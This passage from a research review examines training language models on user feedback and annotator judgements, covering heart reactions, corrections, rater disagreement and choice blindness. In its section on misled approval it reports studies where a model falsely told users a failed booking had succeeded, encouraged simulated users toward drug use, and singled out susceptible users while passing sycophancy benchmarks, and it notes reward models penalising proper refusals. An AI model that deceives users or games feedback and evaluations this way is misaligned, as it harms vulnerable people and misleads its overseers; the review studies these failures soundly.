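| Answers containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

Hearts rose by 9.7 per cent in one version and 28 per cent in another. The smaller gain is uncertain, since its 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about 7 to 187 extra hearts per million answers. The version that received hearts most often had the lowest helpfulness score from a reward model trained on expert annotators' choices.

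Farewells rose because users often give a heart at the end of a pleasant conversation, and in the training data answers with "bye" were twice as likely as average to get one. The farewell was a spurious feature, like the colour of the box in the robot experiment. With the higher weight, the model sometimes replied to gibberish by saying goodbye repeatedly. Both versions trained on hearts asked roughly half as many follow-up questions as the baseline. A heart labelled "solved my problem" would have made the reward model less likely to score goodbyes highly.

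Answers also became more cheerful, and hearts increased most in role-play, relationship support and companionship. The reward model was poor at distinguishing factual answers from false ones. It also tended to score proper refusals low, because people rarely give them hearts. Filtering the training data barely reduced this bias, so the researchers relied on the separate safety score to counter it.

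Hearts did work well for forecasting. Across ten earlier versions of the chat model, the reward model's average score correlated at 0.95 with the change in hearts that users later gave. Meta could therefore use the score to spot an unpopular version before release, though the researchers advise separate checks for helpfulness, accuracy and safety.

### Approval from people who have been misled

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) tested whether training on approval could produce more serious harm. They had language models play the users and trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on these users' ratings with a version of Kahneman–Tversky Optimization.

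In one task, the assistant tried to book a ticket with a tool that returned an error. The simulated user could not see the error and tended to give bad ratings to answers that mentioned it, so the assistant learned to say that the booking had succeeded. In another task, users told a chatbot therapist that they wanted to do something harmful, such as take drugs, and rewarded it for agreeing, so it learned to encourage them.

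The researchers then reduced the share of users who rewarded this encouragement to 2 per cent. The model learned to identify these users from their background details and encouraged them, while giving everyone else suitable advice. Standard benchmarks for sycophancy and toxicity showed no difference between this model and the original.

Adding safety data did little to stop the harmful behavior in the therapy task, even when that data made up 75 per cent of the training data. Using GPT-4o-mini to remove harmful conversations from the training data often helped more. In the booking task, though, the assistant stopped lying and began to talk users out of booking.

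Since the researchers wrote the instructions for the simulated users, these experiments do not show how often real people reward such behavior. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) classified more than 500,000 interactions with Anthropic's assistant Claude that real users had rated thumbs up or thumbs down. They looked for conversations that could distort a person's view of reality, replace their moral judgement or lead them to act against their own values. Conversations with a moderate or severe risk of any of these were rated thumbs up more often than average.

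Ratings differed when the harm seemed to have already happened. Users who had adopted a false belief still gave more thumbs up than average. Users who had acted against their values or accepted a judgement that was not their own gave ratings well below average, and they often expressed regret in the conversation. Users can mark a conversation down only for harm they have noticed. But the ratings cover whole conversations, and nobody knows how the same users would have rated a more careful answer.

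Written reasons would expose some of these problems. If a user wrote "thanks for booking my flight", a developer could check the tool's error log to see whether the booking had failed. But written reasons wouldn't expose the problem when a user believes a false story, because the user would sincerely praise the answer that confirmed it.

Sharma and colleagues also tested a reward model trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers. They wrote 360 prompts designed to invite disempowering replies, had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write 32 answers to each, and used the reward model to select among them. The selected answers were disempowering about as often as answers picked at random would be. The reward model therefore gave little protection against such answers, though it did not strongly favour them, as the raw thumbs ratings might suggest it would.

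### Who clicks

Users click a feedback button on very few answers. At Google, *Reading Between the Lines* found thumbs on about 200 of 36,000 turns (0.6 per cent) with a coding assistant, and in 2 per cent of conversations. Meta's figure of 0.1 per cent covers only hearts, so the two rates are not directly comparable.

Users click more in some kinds of conversation than in others. Meta's researchers found that hearts clustered in conversations about recommendations, personal writing and personal bonds with the AI. Someone who copies working code and closes the window may be just as satisfied but leaves no heart.

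How long users stay also varies with the feedback they give. At Meta, new users whose rate of hearts on the first day was ten percentage points higher had 8 per cent higher odds of being active in the second week, while the same difference in thumbs down went with 7 per cent lower odds. If unhappy users leave sooner, an assistant's later feedback will come increasingly from people who already like it.

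These are associations, and they are better evidence of when people click than of who they are. A developer could learn more by asking a random sample of users for ratings and comparing these with the ratings users volunteer. Sharma and colleagues warn that their rated conversations were not typical of Claude's traffic and may have over-represented problems.

Developers also have to decide how to treat silence. Meta's training data counted every answer without a heart as a 0, so a satisfied user who didn't click was recorded the same way as an annoyed one. *Learning through Discernment* (2026) instead scores only clear verdicts on the result, from 0 for a wrong answer to 100 for one that is exactly right. A language model first decides whether a reaction is a clear verdict, which rules out silence, hedging, sarcasm and thanks for the effort.

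Written messages, by contrast, skew negative. In the Google study, about 7 per cent of turns had a negative tone and 1 per cent a positive one. The researchers suggest that users have to complain to get a better answer but often have no need to comment on a good one. Text can therefore supply many of the complaints missing from hearts, although the absence of a complaint is weak evidence that an answer was good.

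### Finding corrections in conversations

Estimates of how often users correct a model vary widely, even within WildChat's conversations with ChatGPT. In *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction*, Jin, Xu and colleagues (2025) used GPT-4o to classify user messages from more than a million of these conversations. GPT-4o classified 26.5 per cent of the messages as new attempts at an earlier request with some feedback, and only 1.25 per cent as praise. After the fifth turn, the share of new attempts with feedback was 83 per cent.

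*WildFeedback* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2024) used a narrower definition. GPT-4 checked messages against nine signs of dissatisfaction, such as a complaint about a factual error, and nine signs of satisfaction. It found dissatisfaction in about 4 per cent of messages and satisfaction in about 1 per cent. Much of the gap between 4 and 26.5 per cent probably comes from messages that add a detail or clarify the request. "Make it shorter" could be a complaint about the first answer or the next step in the work.

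Language models do not always recognize feedback. GPT-4's agreement with human annotators was 0.69 for satisfaction and 0.50 for dissatisfaction, where 1 is perfect agreement. In conversations that Liu, Zhang and Choi had labelled by hand, GPT-4o-mini found 36 per cent of the feedback, and 39 per cent of the messages it flagged contained no feedback.

Shi and colleagues turned the complaints into preference labels:

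1. GPT-4 finds a message that expresses dissatisfaction.
2. It summarizes what the user wants, for example short and direct answers.
3. A model writes a new answer with this summary in its instructions.
4. The new answer becomes the preferred one. In the main version of the dataset, the answer that caused the complaint becomes the rejected one.

This produced 20,281 pairs. The researchers first trained models to imitate the preferred answers, then used the pairs to train them with DPO. Each pair looks like an ordinary preference label, but the user's reason has shaped the preferred answer.

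Jin and colleagues had Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct revise its own answers using the feedback, and trained it to prefer the revisions. They also added a summary of each user's tastes, drawn from earlier conversations. Among 5,000 users, 36 per cent clearly preferred concise answers and 50 per cent preferred expansive ones.

### What training on corrections added

Both teams reported large gains over their starting models, but they also trained comparison models without users' corrections. The table shows how often a judge model preferred each model's answers to a fixed set of other answers. AlpacaEval 2, a general test of following instructions, adjusts for the length of answers. In the test with real conversations, the judge compared new answers with ChatGPT's original ones.

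| Model and test | Before training | Trained without corrections | Trained with corrections |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1, real conversations (Jin and colleagues) | 32.5 | 46.3 | 52.0 |
| Llama 3.1, AlpacaEval 2 (Jin and colleagues) | 20.9 | 34.7 | 35.2 |
| Phi 3, AlpacaEval 2 (Shi and colleagues) | 24.3 | 32.5 | 34.9 |
| Llama 3, AlpacaEval 2 (Shi and colleagues) | 22.9 | 32.2 | 34.2 |
| Qwen 2, AlpacaEval 2 (Shi and colleagues) | 28.7 | 40.6 | 39.4 |

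In the comparison by Jin and colleagues, the model wrote new answers without seeing its first answer or the user's feedback. This alone produced about 70 per cent of the gain on real conversations and nearly all of it on AlpacaEval 2. The corrections mattered more where the test reflected what particular users wanted. The study's ten raters preferred the model trained on corrections to the original model in 72.6 per cent of cases, but that figure includes the gain from writing new answers.

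*WildFeedback* compared models trained on corrections from real users with models trained on UltraFeedback prompts, for which GPT-4 both wrote the answers and picked the better ones. Training on corrections worked slightly better for two models and slightly worse for Qwen 2. When each small model wrote its own training answers, corrections worked better for all three. The prompts also differed, so part of the advantage may come from training on requests that real users had typed.

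Real corrections also needed heavy filtering. Jin and colleagues used reward models to discard poor revisions and unsuitable prompts. Without this filtering, the gain on real conversations fell from 23.4 points to 2.5. They therefore got their best results by combining written feedback with a reward model. The need for filtering may also help explain the lower WildBench scores that Liu, Zhang and Choi found.

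Corrections may not need much detail to be useful. In a separate experiment on mathematics, simulated users pointed to a faulty step without saying how to fix it. Training on the revised solutions raised average accuracy on four reasoning tests from 26.5 to 31.8 per cent. Jin and colleagues did not report results for solutions revised without the hint, so some of the gain could come from the second attempt.

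*Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* uses each user's next message directly through self-distillation, so it doesn't need to sort messages or rewrite answers. If a user asks for an email and then types "What is 27*4?", the second message hardly changes the token probabilities for the email, so it has little effect on training.

The researchers trained four models on 14,000 WildChat conversations that Shi and colleagues had selected for feedback. Qwen3-8B rose from 49.3 to 51.9 on AlpacaEval 2 and improved slightly on every other test in the main comparison. The smaller Qwen3-4B rose from 37.9 to 46.1 on AlpacaEval 2 but fell from 9.0 to 7.8 on hard mathematics and coding requests. When trained on randomly chosen conversations instead, Qwen3-8B still gained 1.4 points on AlpacaEval 2 but lost 0.6 on the hard requests. These gains are modest, but they required no hand labelling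 and came from conversations with older models.

The method can also adapt a model to one person. In a simulation, another language model played a user who wanted short, casual summaries that a beginner could follow. After 50 interactions, a judge preferred the adapted model's answers to the original's more than 85 per cent of the time. When the simulated user's tastes reversed after 250 interactions, the model soon adjusted. The simulated user's replies may have been clearer and more consistent than a person's.

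Fast adaptation is risky if the user wants something harmful. The researchers acknowledge that their method cannot tell a well-meant correction from an attempt to wear down the model's safety training. Praise has the same problem. Liu, Zhang and Choi found that many praised answers in the LMSYS conversations were responses to jailbreak attempts, where users were encouraging the model to continue. A developer may be able to tell from written feedback what the user wanted and remove the example, but with a thumbs-up the developer has to judge the conversation itself.

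## Surveys and annotation studies: disagreement that labels do not record

A developer who reads users' messages learns only about the users who wrote them, and a forum score reflects only the readers who voted. Even when people respond, their disagreement can go unrecorded, because a majority label leaves out the minority and people who give the same label may have different reasons for it.

### Readers who stay silent

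Many members of online communities read without posting. In *Lurker Demographics* (2000), Blair Nonnecke and Jenny Preece counted the members of email discussion lists who posted nothing for three months. These members made up about 46 per cent of health-support lists and 82 per cent of software-support lists. When Preece, Nonnecke and Dorine Andrews surveyed such readers for *The Top Five Reasons for Lurking* (2004), just over half said they had no need to post, and fewer than one in ten said they disliked the group.

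Most of these readers were probably not hiding an objection, though the survey missed anyone too reluctant to answer it. Both studies are old and concern posting. Much less is known about readers who never vote, because sites rarely publish records of who saw a post and did not vote on it.

Some people keep quiet because they disagree. *Spiral of Silence*, a Montgomery College course chapter, outlines a theory that the German political scientist Elisabeth Noelle-Neumann proposed in 1974. According to the theory, people watch the media and those around them to see which opinions have support. Those who feel outnumbered say less because they fear isolation. Their side then looks smaller than it is, so more of them stop speaking.

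*The “Spiral of Silence” Revisited* (2018), a meta-analysis by Matthes, Knoll and von Sikorski, pooled 66 studies with more than 27,000 participants. The correlation between feeling that others agree and expressing a political opinion was 0.10, and it was no weaker online than offline. The correlation was 0.34 when people talked to family, friends or neighbours about issues that affected them directly.

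A correlation of 0.10 is small. If half of a community feels supported and half comments, a correlation of that size means that about 55 per cent of those who feel supported comment, compared with 45 per cent of those who feel outnumbered. If 60 readers like a post and 40 dislike it, then at those rates 33 who like it and 18 who dislike it would comment, so the 60:40 split would look like about 65:35 in the comments. With a correlation of 0.34, it would look like about 75:25.

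The theory also predicts that the gap will grow over time, which a single survey cannot test. In *Observing the "spiral" in the spiral of silence*, Matthes surveyed the same people three times about unemployment and examined whether changes in the opinion climate were related to changes in how openly they spoke. The results supported the prediction. But the study covered only one topic, and growing confidence may lead people both to speak more and to believe that others agree with them.

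A forum score publicly shows which opinions have support, so it could discourage critics in this way. The effect should be weaker on voting than on writing, because an anonymous downvote does not expose the voter to isolation. None of these studies tested that difference directly.

### Annotators who are outvoted

When several annotators judge the same pair of answers, developers usually keep only the majority's choice. In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) recovered the individual judgements behind two such datasets, MultiPref (about 10,000 pairs with four annotators each) and HelpSteer2 (about 12,000 pairs with three to five annotators each). The public version of HelpSteer2 had omitted the pairs with the most disagreement.

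Annotators preferred different answers in 39 per cent of MultiPref pairs and 24 per cent of HelpSteer2 pairs. These figures exclude pairs where everyone had at most a slight preference. The researchers read samples of the split pairs to work out why people might have disagreed, and a disagreement could have more than one cause.

| Likely cause of disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
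| Length and amount of detail | 38% | 44% |
| Layout, such as lists and headings | 20% | 32% |
| Request open to more than one interpretation | 20% | 22% |
| Taste in creative writing | 14% | 22% |
| Technical level | 10% | 10% |
| Errors in an answer | 14% | 24% |
| Two different ways of refusing | 20% | 0% |
| Refusal on grounds of safety | 16% | 0% |
| One answer complies, the other refuses | 5% | 4% |
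| Refusal on grounds of ability | 4% | 4% |

In one comparison, a user asked whether a gold or a silver necklace makes the better gift, and the two answers were 356 and 53 words long. Annotators disagreed about how long an answer they wanted, although reward models often learn to favour longer ones.

The researchers inferred these causes, and they agreed with one another only moderately when they sorted the same pairs. An annotator who chose the short necklace answer may have liked its advice and not cared about its length. A sentence from each annotator explaining their choice would have been better evidence.

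Zhang, Wang and colleagues also tested whether reward models' scores reflect disagreement. Ideally, a model would score two answers closer together when people disagree about which is better than when they agree. Given one strongly split pair and one agreed pair, both drawn at random, guessing would identify the split pair half the time. The score gaps of a Bradley–Terry model trained on majority labels identified it 46 per cent of the time on MultiPref and 48 per cent on HelpSteer2. Training on every individual label instead did not help.

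The researchers got better results by having the model predict a mean and a spread for each answer's score. During training, they counted a score difference under 0.5 as a tie, one from 0.5 to 1.5 as a slight preference, and anything larger as a strong one. This model predicted annotators' choices as accurately as the ordinary model. It still missed many splits, identifying the split pair 62 per cent of the time on MultiPref and 58 per cent on HelpSteer2.

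On MultiPref, an LLM judge also picked a winner about as often when annotators disagreed (73.8 per cent of pairs) as when they agreed (73.1 per cent). Siding with three annotators against one is reasonable if the aim is to rank models by majority preference. It becomes a problem when the dispute is over policy and the judge consistently favours one side. When annotators were split between an answer that complied with a risky request and one that refused, the judge chose the compliant answer 68 per cent of the time and the refusal 18 per cent.

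The same bias can affect benchmarks. Of the 50 most divisive prompts the researchers found in WildBench, 21 involved a choice between complying and refusing, and the benchmark's judge preferred compliance every time. A model that refuses such requests because of its developer's policy would lose points.

### One person, two answers

Some apparent disagreement between annotators comes from individual annotators rating inconsistently. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) searched PRISM for cases where the same annotator had rated the same answer to the same prompt at least 15 points apart on a 100-point scale. It found 44, with gaps of up to 90 points. The search covered only large gaps, so it does not show how common they are.

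In *PRISM-X*, Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026) provide better evidence of how common inconsistency is. They invited PRISM's participants back two years later to talk to four models at once, then rank them and rate each from 0 to 100. In 68.8 per cent of trials, the highest-rated model was also ranked first. In the rest, people changed their favourite within minutes, even though only the form of the question had changed.

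Written explanations can show why an annotator's ratings and choices conflict. In *Peering Through Preferences* (2023), annotators who rated single answers mostly wrote about what made each answer good, while those who chose between two answers wrote about differences, for example that the losing answer was "a bit unnatural". The two tasks seem to draw attention to different qualities, so an annotator can give conflicting verdicts without being careless.

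### Datasets that keep individual judgements

Some datasets do not record which judgements came from the same person. *PEARL* (2026) reports that Arena's public data comes from around 200,000 anonymous users and has no persistent user identifiers, whereas PRISM's data has them. Community Alignment, a dataset from Meta, goes further than PRISM. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) compares it with PRISM and Anthropic's HH-RLHF.

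| | HH-RLHF | PRISM | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparisons | 169,352 | 27,172 | 233,319 |
| Annotators | 115 | 1,500 | 3,603 |
| Individual annotators distinguishable | No | Yes | Yes |
| Median comparisons per annotator | Unknown | 19 | 67 |
| Annotators per prompt | 1 | 1 | At least 10 for 2,582 prompts |
| Written feedback | None | On whole conversations | On 44% of comparisons |

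When a prompt has only one annotator, no one can be outvoted, but there is also no way to see whether others would disagree. The 2,582 shared prompts in Community Alignment are therefore especially useful, because they show how opinion divides on the same set of answers.

Zhang, Milli and colleagues also describe disagreement that is lost before anyone votes, because annotators can only choose among the answers on offer. If someone grieving would like a reply that draws on their faith, but every candidate is secular, the record will show a preference for a secular reply.

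To see how often this might happen, the researchers surveyed 15,000 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Participants chose between answers that the researchers had selected to express different values, such as secular or traditional ones. Preferences varied widely within every country. When 21 language models answered the same questions in English, their answers covered only 41 per cent of the range of human preferences. On average, only 15 per cent of sets of four answers sampled in the usual way included one with traditional values.

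The figure rose to 60 per cent when the researchers simply asked a model to write four responses "that represent diverse values". Models trained on pairs from these sets also learned whichever values the researchers were aiming for, winning roughly 70 to 90 per cent of comparisons with their original versions, compared with about half for models trained on ordinary pairs. A language model supplied the labels and judged the results, so this shows what models can learn from the pairs but is weaker evidence of how real annotators would use them. Written reasons might have revealed the problem, since an annotator could write that all four answers ignored religion, but the annotator would still need better candidates to have a suitable answer to vote for.

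### What the written explanations revealed

*What's In My Human Feedback?* (Movva, Milli and colleagues, 2025) used Community Alignment's explanations to check a method for finding what preference data contains. A program learned, without using the explanations, the typical ways in which paired answers differed, such as using emoji or giving concrete steps. It marked about four such differences in each pair. In a sample of 5,000 pairs, 60.4 per cent of the annotators' explanations matched at least one of the marked differences, compared with 33.3 per cent for differences picked at random from those absent in the pair.

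The program had therefore found many of the qualities that annotators wrote about. But a third of explanations matched by chance, and two fifths did not match. Some of the unmatched explanations were too brief or vague to match anything, and others may have named a quality that the program missed.

Movva and colleagues also found opposite preferences in different datasets. In HH-RLHF, answers that engaged with violent or illegal requests were 14 percentage points less likely to win. On Arena, answers that refused a request were 31 points less likely to win. Reddit users favoured slang and jokes, while PRISM's annotators preferred a neutral, formal tone. Developers often combine such datasets, and the preferences in the larger one can then override those in the smaller, although the annotators never judged the same answers.

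PRISM has less written feedback on particular choices, but its participants also described what they wanted from AI in general. After a conversation, they rated how much each of seven qualities had mattered in choosing the best first answer (*Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, 2026). In *What Do People Actually Want From AI?*, Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale (2026) analysed the 1,500 general statements, which averaged 40 words. Truthfulness was the most common request, at 49 per cent, and no other value reached 25 per cent.

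Participants meant different things by truthfulness. Some wanted claims with sources, some wanted expert opinion, and some wanted the model to express unpopular views. A menu of one-word reasons would hide these differences, because all three groups could tick "truthful" and then disagree about the next answer. Participants also disagreed openly about how human a model should seem and how strict its safety limits should be. Many wrote conditions that a vote can't express, such as what the model should do by default and what it should do only on request.

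The statements were short, and participants probably wrote whatever came to mind first. Two people who sorted the statements by value agreed only moderately (0.49, where 1 is perfect agreement), so the percentages are approximate. The opinions seem fairly durable, though. When Kirk and colleagues showed 530 returning participants what they had written two years earlier, 92 per cent said it still reflected their preferences.

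This individual information was harder to use than to collect. Kirk and colleagues compared four versions of Llama, three with 8 billion parameters and the fourth with either 8 or 70 billion. Participants saw one answer from each and picked a favourite.

| Version | Chosen as favourite |
|---|---|
| Trained on PRISM, adapted to each participant | 31.8% |
| Trained on everyone's PRISM preferences together | 28.5% |
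| Unchanged model | 22.0% |
| Given a written description of the participant | 17.7% |

Most of the gain came from pooled preferences, and adapting the model to each person added little. This is some evidence that users do not lose much when a model is trained on combined votes. However, the median participant had supplied only 19 comparisons, and PRISM's candidate answers did not vary much in the values they expressed. The written descriptions did badly largely because they led to shorter answers, so this result does not show that people's own words are useless for adapting a model.

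### When written reasons are outvoted

Collecting reasons does not by itself protect a minority. *CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026) describes an OpenAI project in which about 1,000 people from 19 countries ranked four answers to each of up to 20 contentious prompts. Participants then rated six ready-made criteria from minus 10 (avoid this) to 10 (do this), and could write and rate their own. The researchers discarded entries such as "+1" and "I like this", which expressed approval without giving a reason.

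One prompt asked about the economic advantages of polygyny in rural Senegal. One criterion required the model to avoid religious commentary unless the user asked for it, and another required it to explain the relevant Islamic context. The full dataset includes these two criteria, but a shorter version, which keeps up to four highly rated criteria per prompt that do not conflict, omits both.

Scores based on the full and shortened lists predicted the preferences of people in a follow-up study about equally well. With either list, people chose the higher-scoring answer in slightly more than 60 per cent of individual comparisons, and the scores matched the crowd's average ordering about three quarters of the time. But these tests measure agreement with the typical participant, so a list without the conflicting criteria could fail a small group completely and still do well.

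The full list lets a developer see the conflict and decide what to do about it. The project grew out of a survey that OpenAI had already used in this way. OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) reports that the company compared the views of more than 1,000 people with its Model Spec, the document that sets out how its models should behave, and changed the document in response to some of the disagreements.

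### Telling a mistake from a different reading

A minority label may come from a sensible interpretation or from a slip, and the label alone doesn't show which. Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues (2024) separated the two for natural language inference in *VariErr NLI*. In this task, annotators read a premise and a hypothesis and decide whether the hypothesis follows from the premise (entailment), conflicts with it (contradiction) or does neither (neutral).

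Four annotators labelled 500 items and wrote a sentence to explain each label. They could give more than one label per item. At least a month later, they saw all the labels and explanations for each item, including their own, with the names removed, and judged whether each explanation made sense. The researchers counted a label as an error if nobody who had given it still accepted their own explanation.

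The annotators gave three different labels to one item. Its premise was that low costs might bring the price of newspaper preprints down to 5 or 6 cents each, and its hypothesis was "Newspaper preprints can cost as much as $5."

| Label | Explanation | Writer's later view | Other three annotators |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral (two annotators) | The premise says how low the price can go, but not how high | Both accepted | All accepted |
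| Contradiction | The premise says 5 or 6 cents, not $5 | Rejected | Two of three accepted |
| Entailment | The price is 5 dollars | Rejected | All rejected |

One annotator chose contradiction and one chose entailment, so the two answers look equally weak from the labels alone. The explanations show that the annotator who chose entailment had read cents as dollars. The one who chose contradiction had read the figures correctly but took the lowest possible price for the usual one. That annotator no longer found this reading reasonable, but two colleagues did. Both labels are errors under the researchers' strict rule, while a rule based on colleagues' judgements would keep contradiction, so someone still has to decide whose judgement counts even when explanations are available.

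Annotators withdrew about 11 per cent of their own explanations, and 188 of the 500 items contained at least one error. Agreement on the labels rose from 0.35 to 0.50 after the researchers removed labels whose explanations had been withdrawn, and to 0.69 when they kept only labels whose explanations at least two colleagues had accepted. Part of this rise is automatic, because removing unpopular labels leaves less to disagree about. Annotators may also have deferred to explanations they had just read. But much of the disagreement was not error, since the items still had an average of 1.5 labels each after the withdrawals.

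These rates would be lower in ordinary data, because the items came from a collection chosen for its disagreement. The method is slow. Each of the four annotators spent about 26 hours on the first round and 15 on the second, or almost 20 minutes per item for all four combined. Automatic tools could not replace the second round, because even the best one tested, GPT-4, was worse than people at finding the errors.

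*From Ground Truth to Measurement* (2026) applies a statistical model to the same data and points out that the two rounds make it possible to estimate an item's difficulty separately from lasting differences between annotators.

### The same label for different reasons

Annotators also gave different explanations for labels they agreed on. In another item, the premise was that an unnamed group had made little effort to convert people or expand inland, despite the Jesuit presence in Asia. The hypothesis was that the Jesuit presence had helped convert people, which made expansion possible. All four annotators chose contradiction, but three mentioned both conversion and territory in their explanations, while the fourth mentioned only territory. If the hypothesis had been about conversion alone, the fourth annotator's explanation would no longer have supported the label.

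LiveNLI, an earlier dataset, added explanations to 122 items. Weber-Genzel and colleagues credit it with showing that annotators often agree on a label for different reasons. The difference matters to a developer when those reasons favour different answers, as with the red and blue boxes.

Chen, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Human Label Variation as Stable Signal*, asked whether each annotator has a consistent way of explaining. They used VariErr and a dataset on whether two sentences mean the same thing, each with four annotators. Explanations of the same item tend to be similar because they share a subject, so the researchers converted each label and explanation into an embedding and removed the part that pointed in the same direction as the item's embedding, much as ReCouPLe split a robot's movements.

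On VariErr, a classifier could then identify which of the four annotators had written a single explanation 57 per cent of the time, compared with 25 per cent by guessing. When it received the average of 50 explanations by the same person, it was right 96 per cent of the time. Some annotators, for example, regularly checked for unsupported claims, while others paid more attention to uncertainty. Writing style, such as sentence length or the use of "might", also helped distinguish them, but they remained easy to identify after the researchers removed the effects of such features.

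Chen and colleagues then trained language models to label and explain items as a given annotator would. They first trained a separate copy on each annotator's past work, then applied DPO, with that annotator's explanation as the preferred answer and a colleague's explanation of the same label as the rejected one. Because the label was the same in both answers, the model had to learn from the explanations. An explanation was rejected for being less typical of the annotator being imitated, not for being wrong.

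Another language model matched each imitation to an annotator. For Qwen3-4B's imitations on VariErr, 30.0 per cent of the matches were correct after the first stage and 32.8 per cent after the second, only a little better than guessing. On the other dataset, the figures were 51.2 and 56.0 per cent. Like the human explanations, the imitations were much easier to recognize in groups.

A model can therefore retain an annotator's habits, which would be lost in a majority label. But the method needs hundreds of explanations from each person, and Chen and colleagues tested it on only four people per dataset. Like other machine-written rationales, these imitations may miss a person's unusual reasons.

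### People who leave no reasons

Explanations come only from people who respond. Hitzig and colleagues warn that their participants had opted in and varied in how well they could put their wishes into words. Someone with a firm preference but little confidence in writing may contribute only a ranking to such a dataset.

Asking for text could also deter people who would have voted, partly because a comment may stay online for years. In a preregistered experiment with 772 people, participants were less willing to give a political opinion on three of the four topics tested when the message would last longer. Whether they thought others agreed with them made no clear difference. The people most likely to drop out may therefore be those with the most to lose from a permanent record, whichever side they are on. Making reasons anonymous and optional would reduce this risk. Ready-made criteria like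 those in CoVal would too, though they may steer people towards concerns they would not have raised themselves.

Some researchers use language models to stand in for missing people. Kirk and colleagues tested this by having GPT-4o play each returning participant, based on that person's background and written statements. On average, its ranking of the four models was similar to the participants'. But even after reading a participant's real conversations, it picked that person's favourite only 40.1 per cent of the time, compared with 25 per cent for guessing. The simulated participants were also far more alike than the real ones when they held their own conversations, which makes them a poor source of the minority opinions missing from a record.

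## Psychological experiments: whether stated reasons are the real ones

Most of the annotation studies assumed that people's stated reasons were their real ones. If an annotator writes that they preferred an answer because it was accurate, a developer who trains a model on that explanation assumes that accuracy decided the choice. Psychologists have tested this kind of assumption since the 1970s by controlling some of the influences on people's choices and then asking them to explain those choices.

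### Explanations that miss the cause

In the best-known test, reported in *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977), Nisbett and Wilson asked 52 shoppers which of four pairs of nylon stockings was the best quality. The pairs were identical, but shoppers chose the far-right pair almost four times as often as the far-left one. Nobody gave position as a reason, and almost everyone denied its influence when the researchers asked about it directly.

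People can also mistake an effect for a cause. Students watched an interview with a teacher who had a European accent and acted either warmly or coldly. Most who saw the cold version found his accent irritating and said this had lowered their opinion of him. The comparison with the warm version shows that their low opinion of him had made his accent seem irritating. A forum reader who rejects a post's conclusion might just as sincerely blame its tone.

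Other participants said they were influenced by things that had no effect. Students read an extract from a novel either with or without a description of a baby's dirty crib. The extract moved both groups equally, but 86 per cent of those who read the description said it increased the emotional impact.

Nisbett and Wilson conclude that people asked for a reason don't examine what happened in their minds. They judge what would plausibly cause such a response, much as an outsider would. People who had only read about some of these experiments predicted nearly the same influences that participants reported. On this theory, an explanation will be right when the real cause is noticeable and plausible. An annotator could correctly write that they chose an answer because it cited sources, but would hardly ever write that they chose it because it was shown on the right.

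The evidence has weaknesses, several of which the researchers admit. They chose situations where they expected people to be wrong. Some shoppers may have denied the effect of position to avoid looking foolish, and participants who named another cause may have been right that it contributed. *Subjects' access to cognitive processes* (1981) objected that the researchers' review of earlier work was selective and that participants may have been responding to what the experimenters seemed to expect. *Telling Just What We Know* (2025) argued that sceptics who cite the stockings are mistaken about what introspection should be able to reveal. The stockings are also an extreme case because any reason based on quality had to be wrong, whereas two AI answers nearly always differ in ways that could justify a preference.

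### Defending a choice one did not make

In *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005) asked participants to choose the more attractive of two photographed faces and then explain their choice with the photograph in front of them. In some trials the experimenter used sleight of hand to give them the photograph they had rejected. Participants reported the switch in only 13 per cent of these trials. In the rest, they usually gave reasons for preferring the face they had rejected.

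The researchers called this choice blindness, and in *How something can be said about Telling More Than We Can Know* (2006) they linked it to Nisbett and Wilson's work. According to a British Psychological Society digest, people explained switched choices with as much detail, confidence and emotion as real ones. A developer reading the explanations could not have identified the false ones by their style.

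Detection rates vary widely. *Sad Facial Expressions Increase Choice Blindness* reports that people detected 34.4 per cent of switches when the faces had neutral expressions and 17.8 per cent when they were sad. The rate also depends on when researchers count a detection. In *Warnings to Counter Choice Blindness for Identification Decisions*, participants reported 18.9 per cent of switches at the time, or 60.9 per cent including those they mentioned later. People who correct a switch may not suspect a trick. In *Self-delivered misinformation*, participants corrected 61 per cent of the questionnaire answers that researchers had secretly altered, but most participants showed no suspicion, and those who made corrections blamed their own misreading or a slip of the pen.

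The main criticism is that people may notice a switch and say nothing. In *Restoring sight in choice blindness*, Grassi, Hoeppe and colleagues (2025) measured people's pupils, which widen with surprise, as they chose between photographs. Their pupils widened when the wrong photograph appeared, whether or not they reported the switch. Some participants also said afterwards that they had noticed switches without mentioning them. Grassi and colleagues conclude that people usually fail to report the switch rather than fail to notice it. A wider pupil doesn't prove that someone knew what was wrong, though, and some of the comparisons involved few people. Johansson had answered an earlier version of the criticism by saying that interviews after the 2005 experiment confirmed the effect was real.

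This dispute matters less for collecting rationales than for theories of the mind, because an annotator who notices that the wrong answer is on the screen and defends it out of politeness has still written a false reason.

### Switched answers in preference labelling

Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, carried out this test on people who were judging AI answers. Fifty participants each compared 20 pairs of answers from Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset and picked the better one in each pair. They then explained half of their choices, each on a page that showed only one answer, labelled as the one they had picked. In four cases per person, it was the answer they had rejected. Participants objected to 9 per cent of the 200 switches, and 39 of the 50 never objected.

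One question was why Lucifer is called the morning star. A participant chose an answer about Venus's association with the devil. The next page showed the answer they had rejected, which wrongly called Lucifer a planet and the brightest object in the sky after the sun and moon. The participant praised it as "specific and accurate" and repeated the claim about brightness.

Some explanations fit the answer the participant had actually chosen, so those participants still remembered something of it. Others were too vague to fit one answer better than the other. Forty per cent of participants showed some awareness of the switches, though nine of them described the trick only in the final questionnaire.

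The design made switches easy to miss. The explanation page did not show the two answers side by side, and participants agreed with the dataset's original labels only 56.1 per cent of the time, so many choices were probably close. An annotator who can still see both answers should notice more switches.

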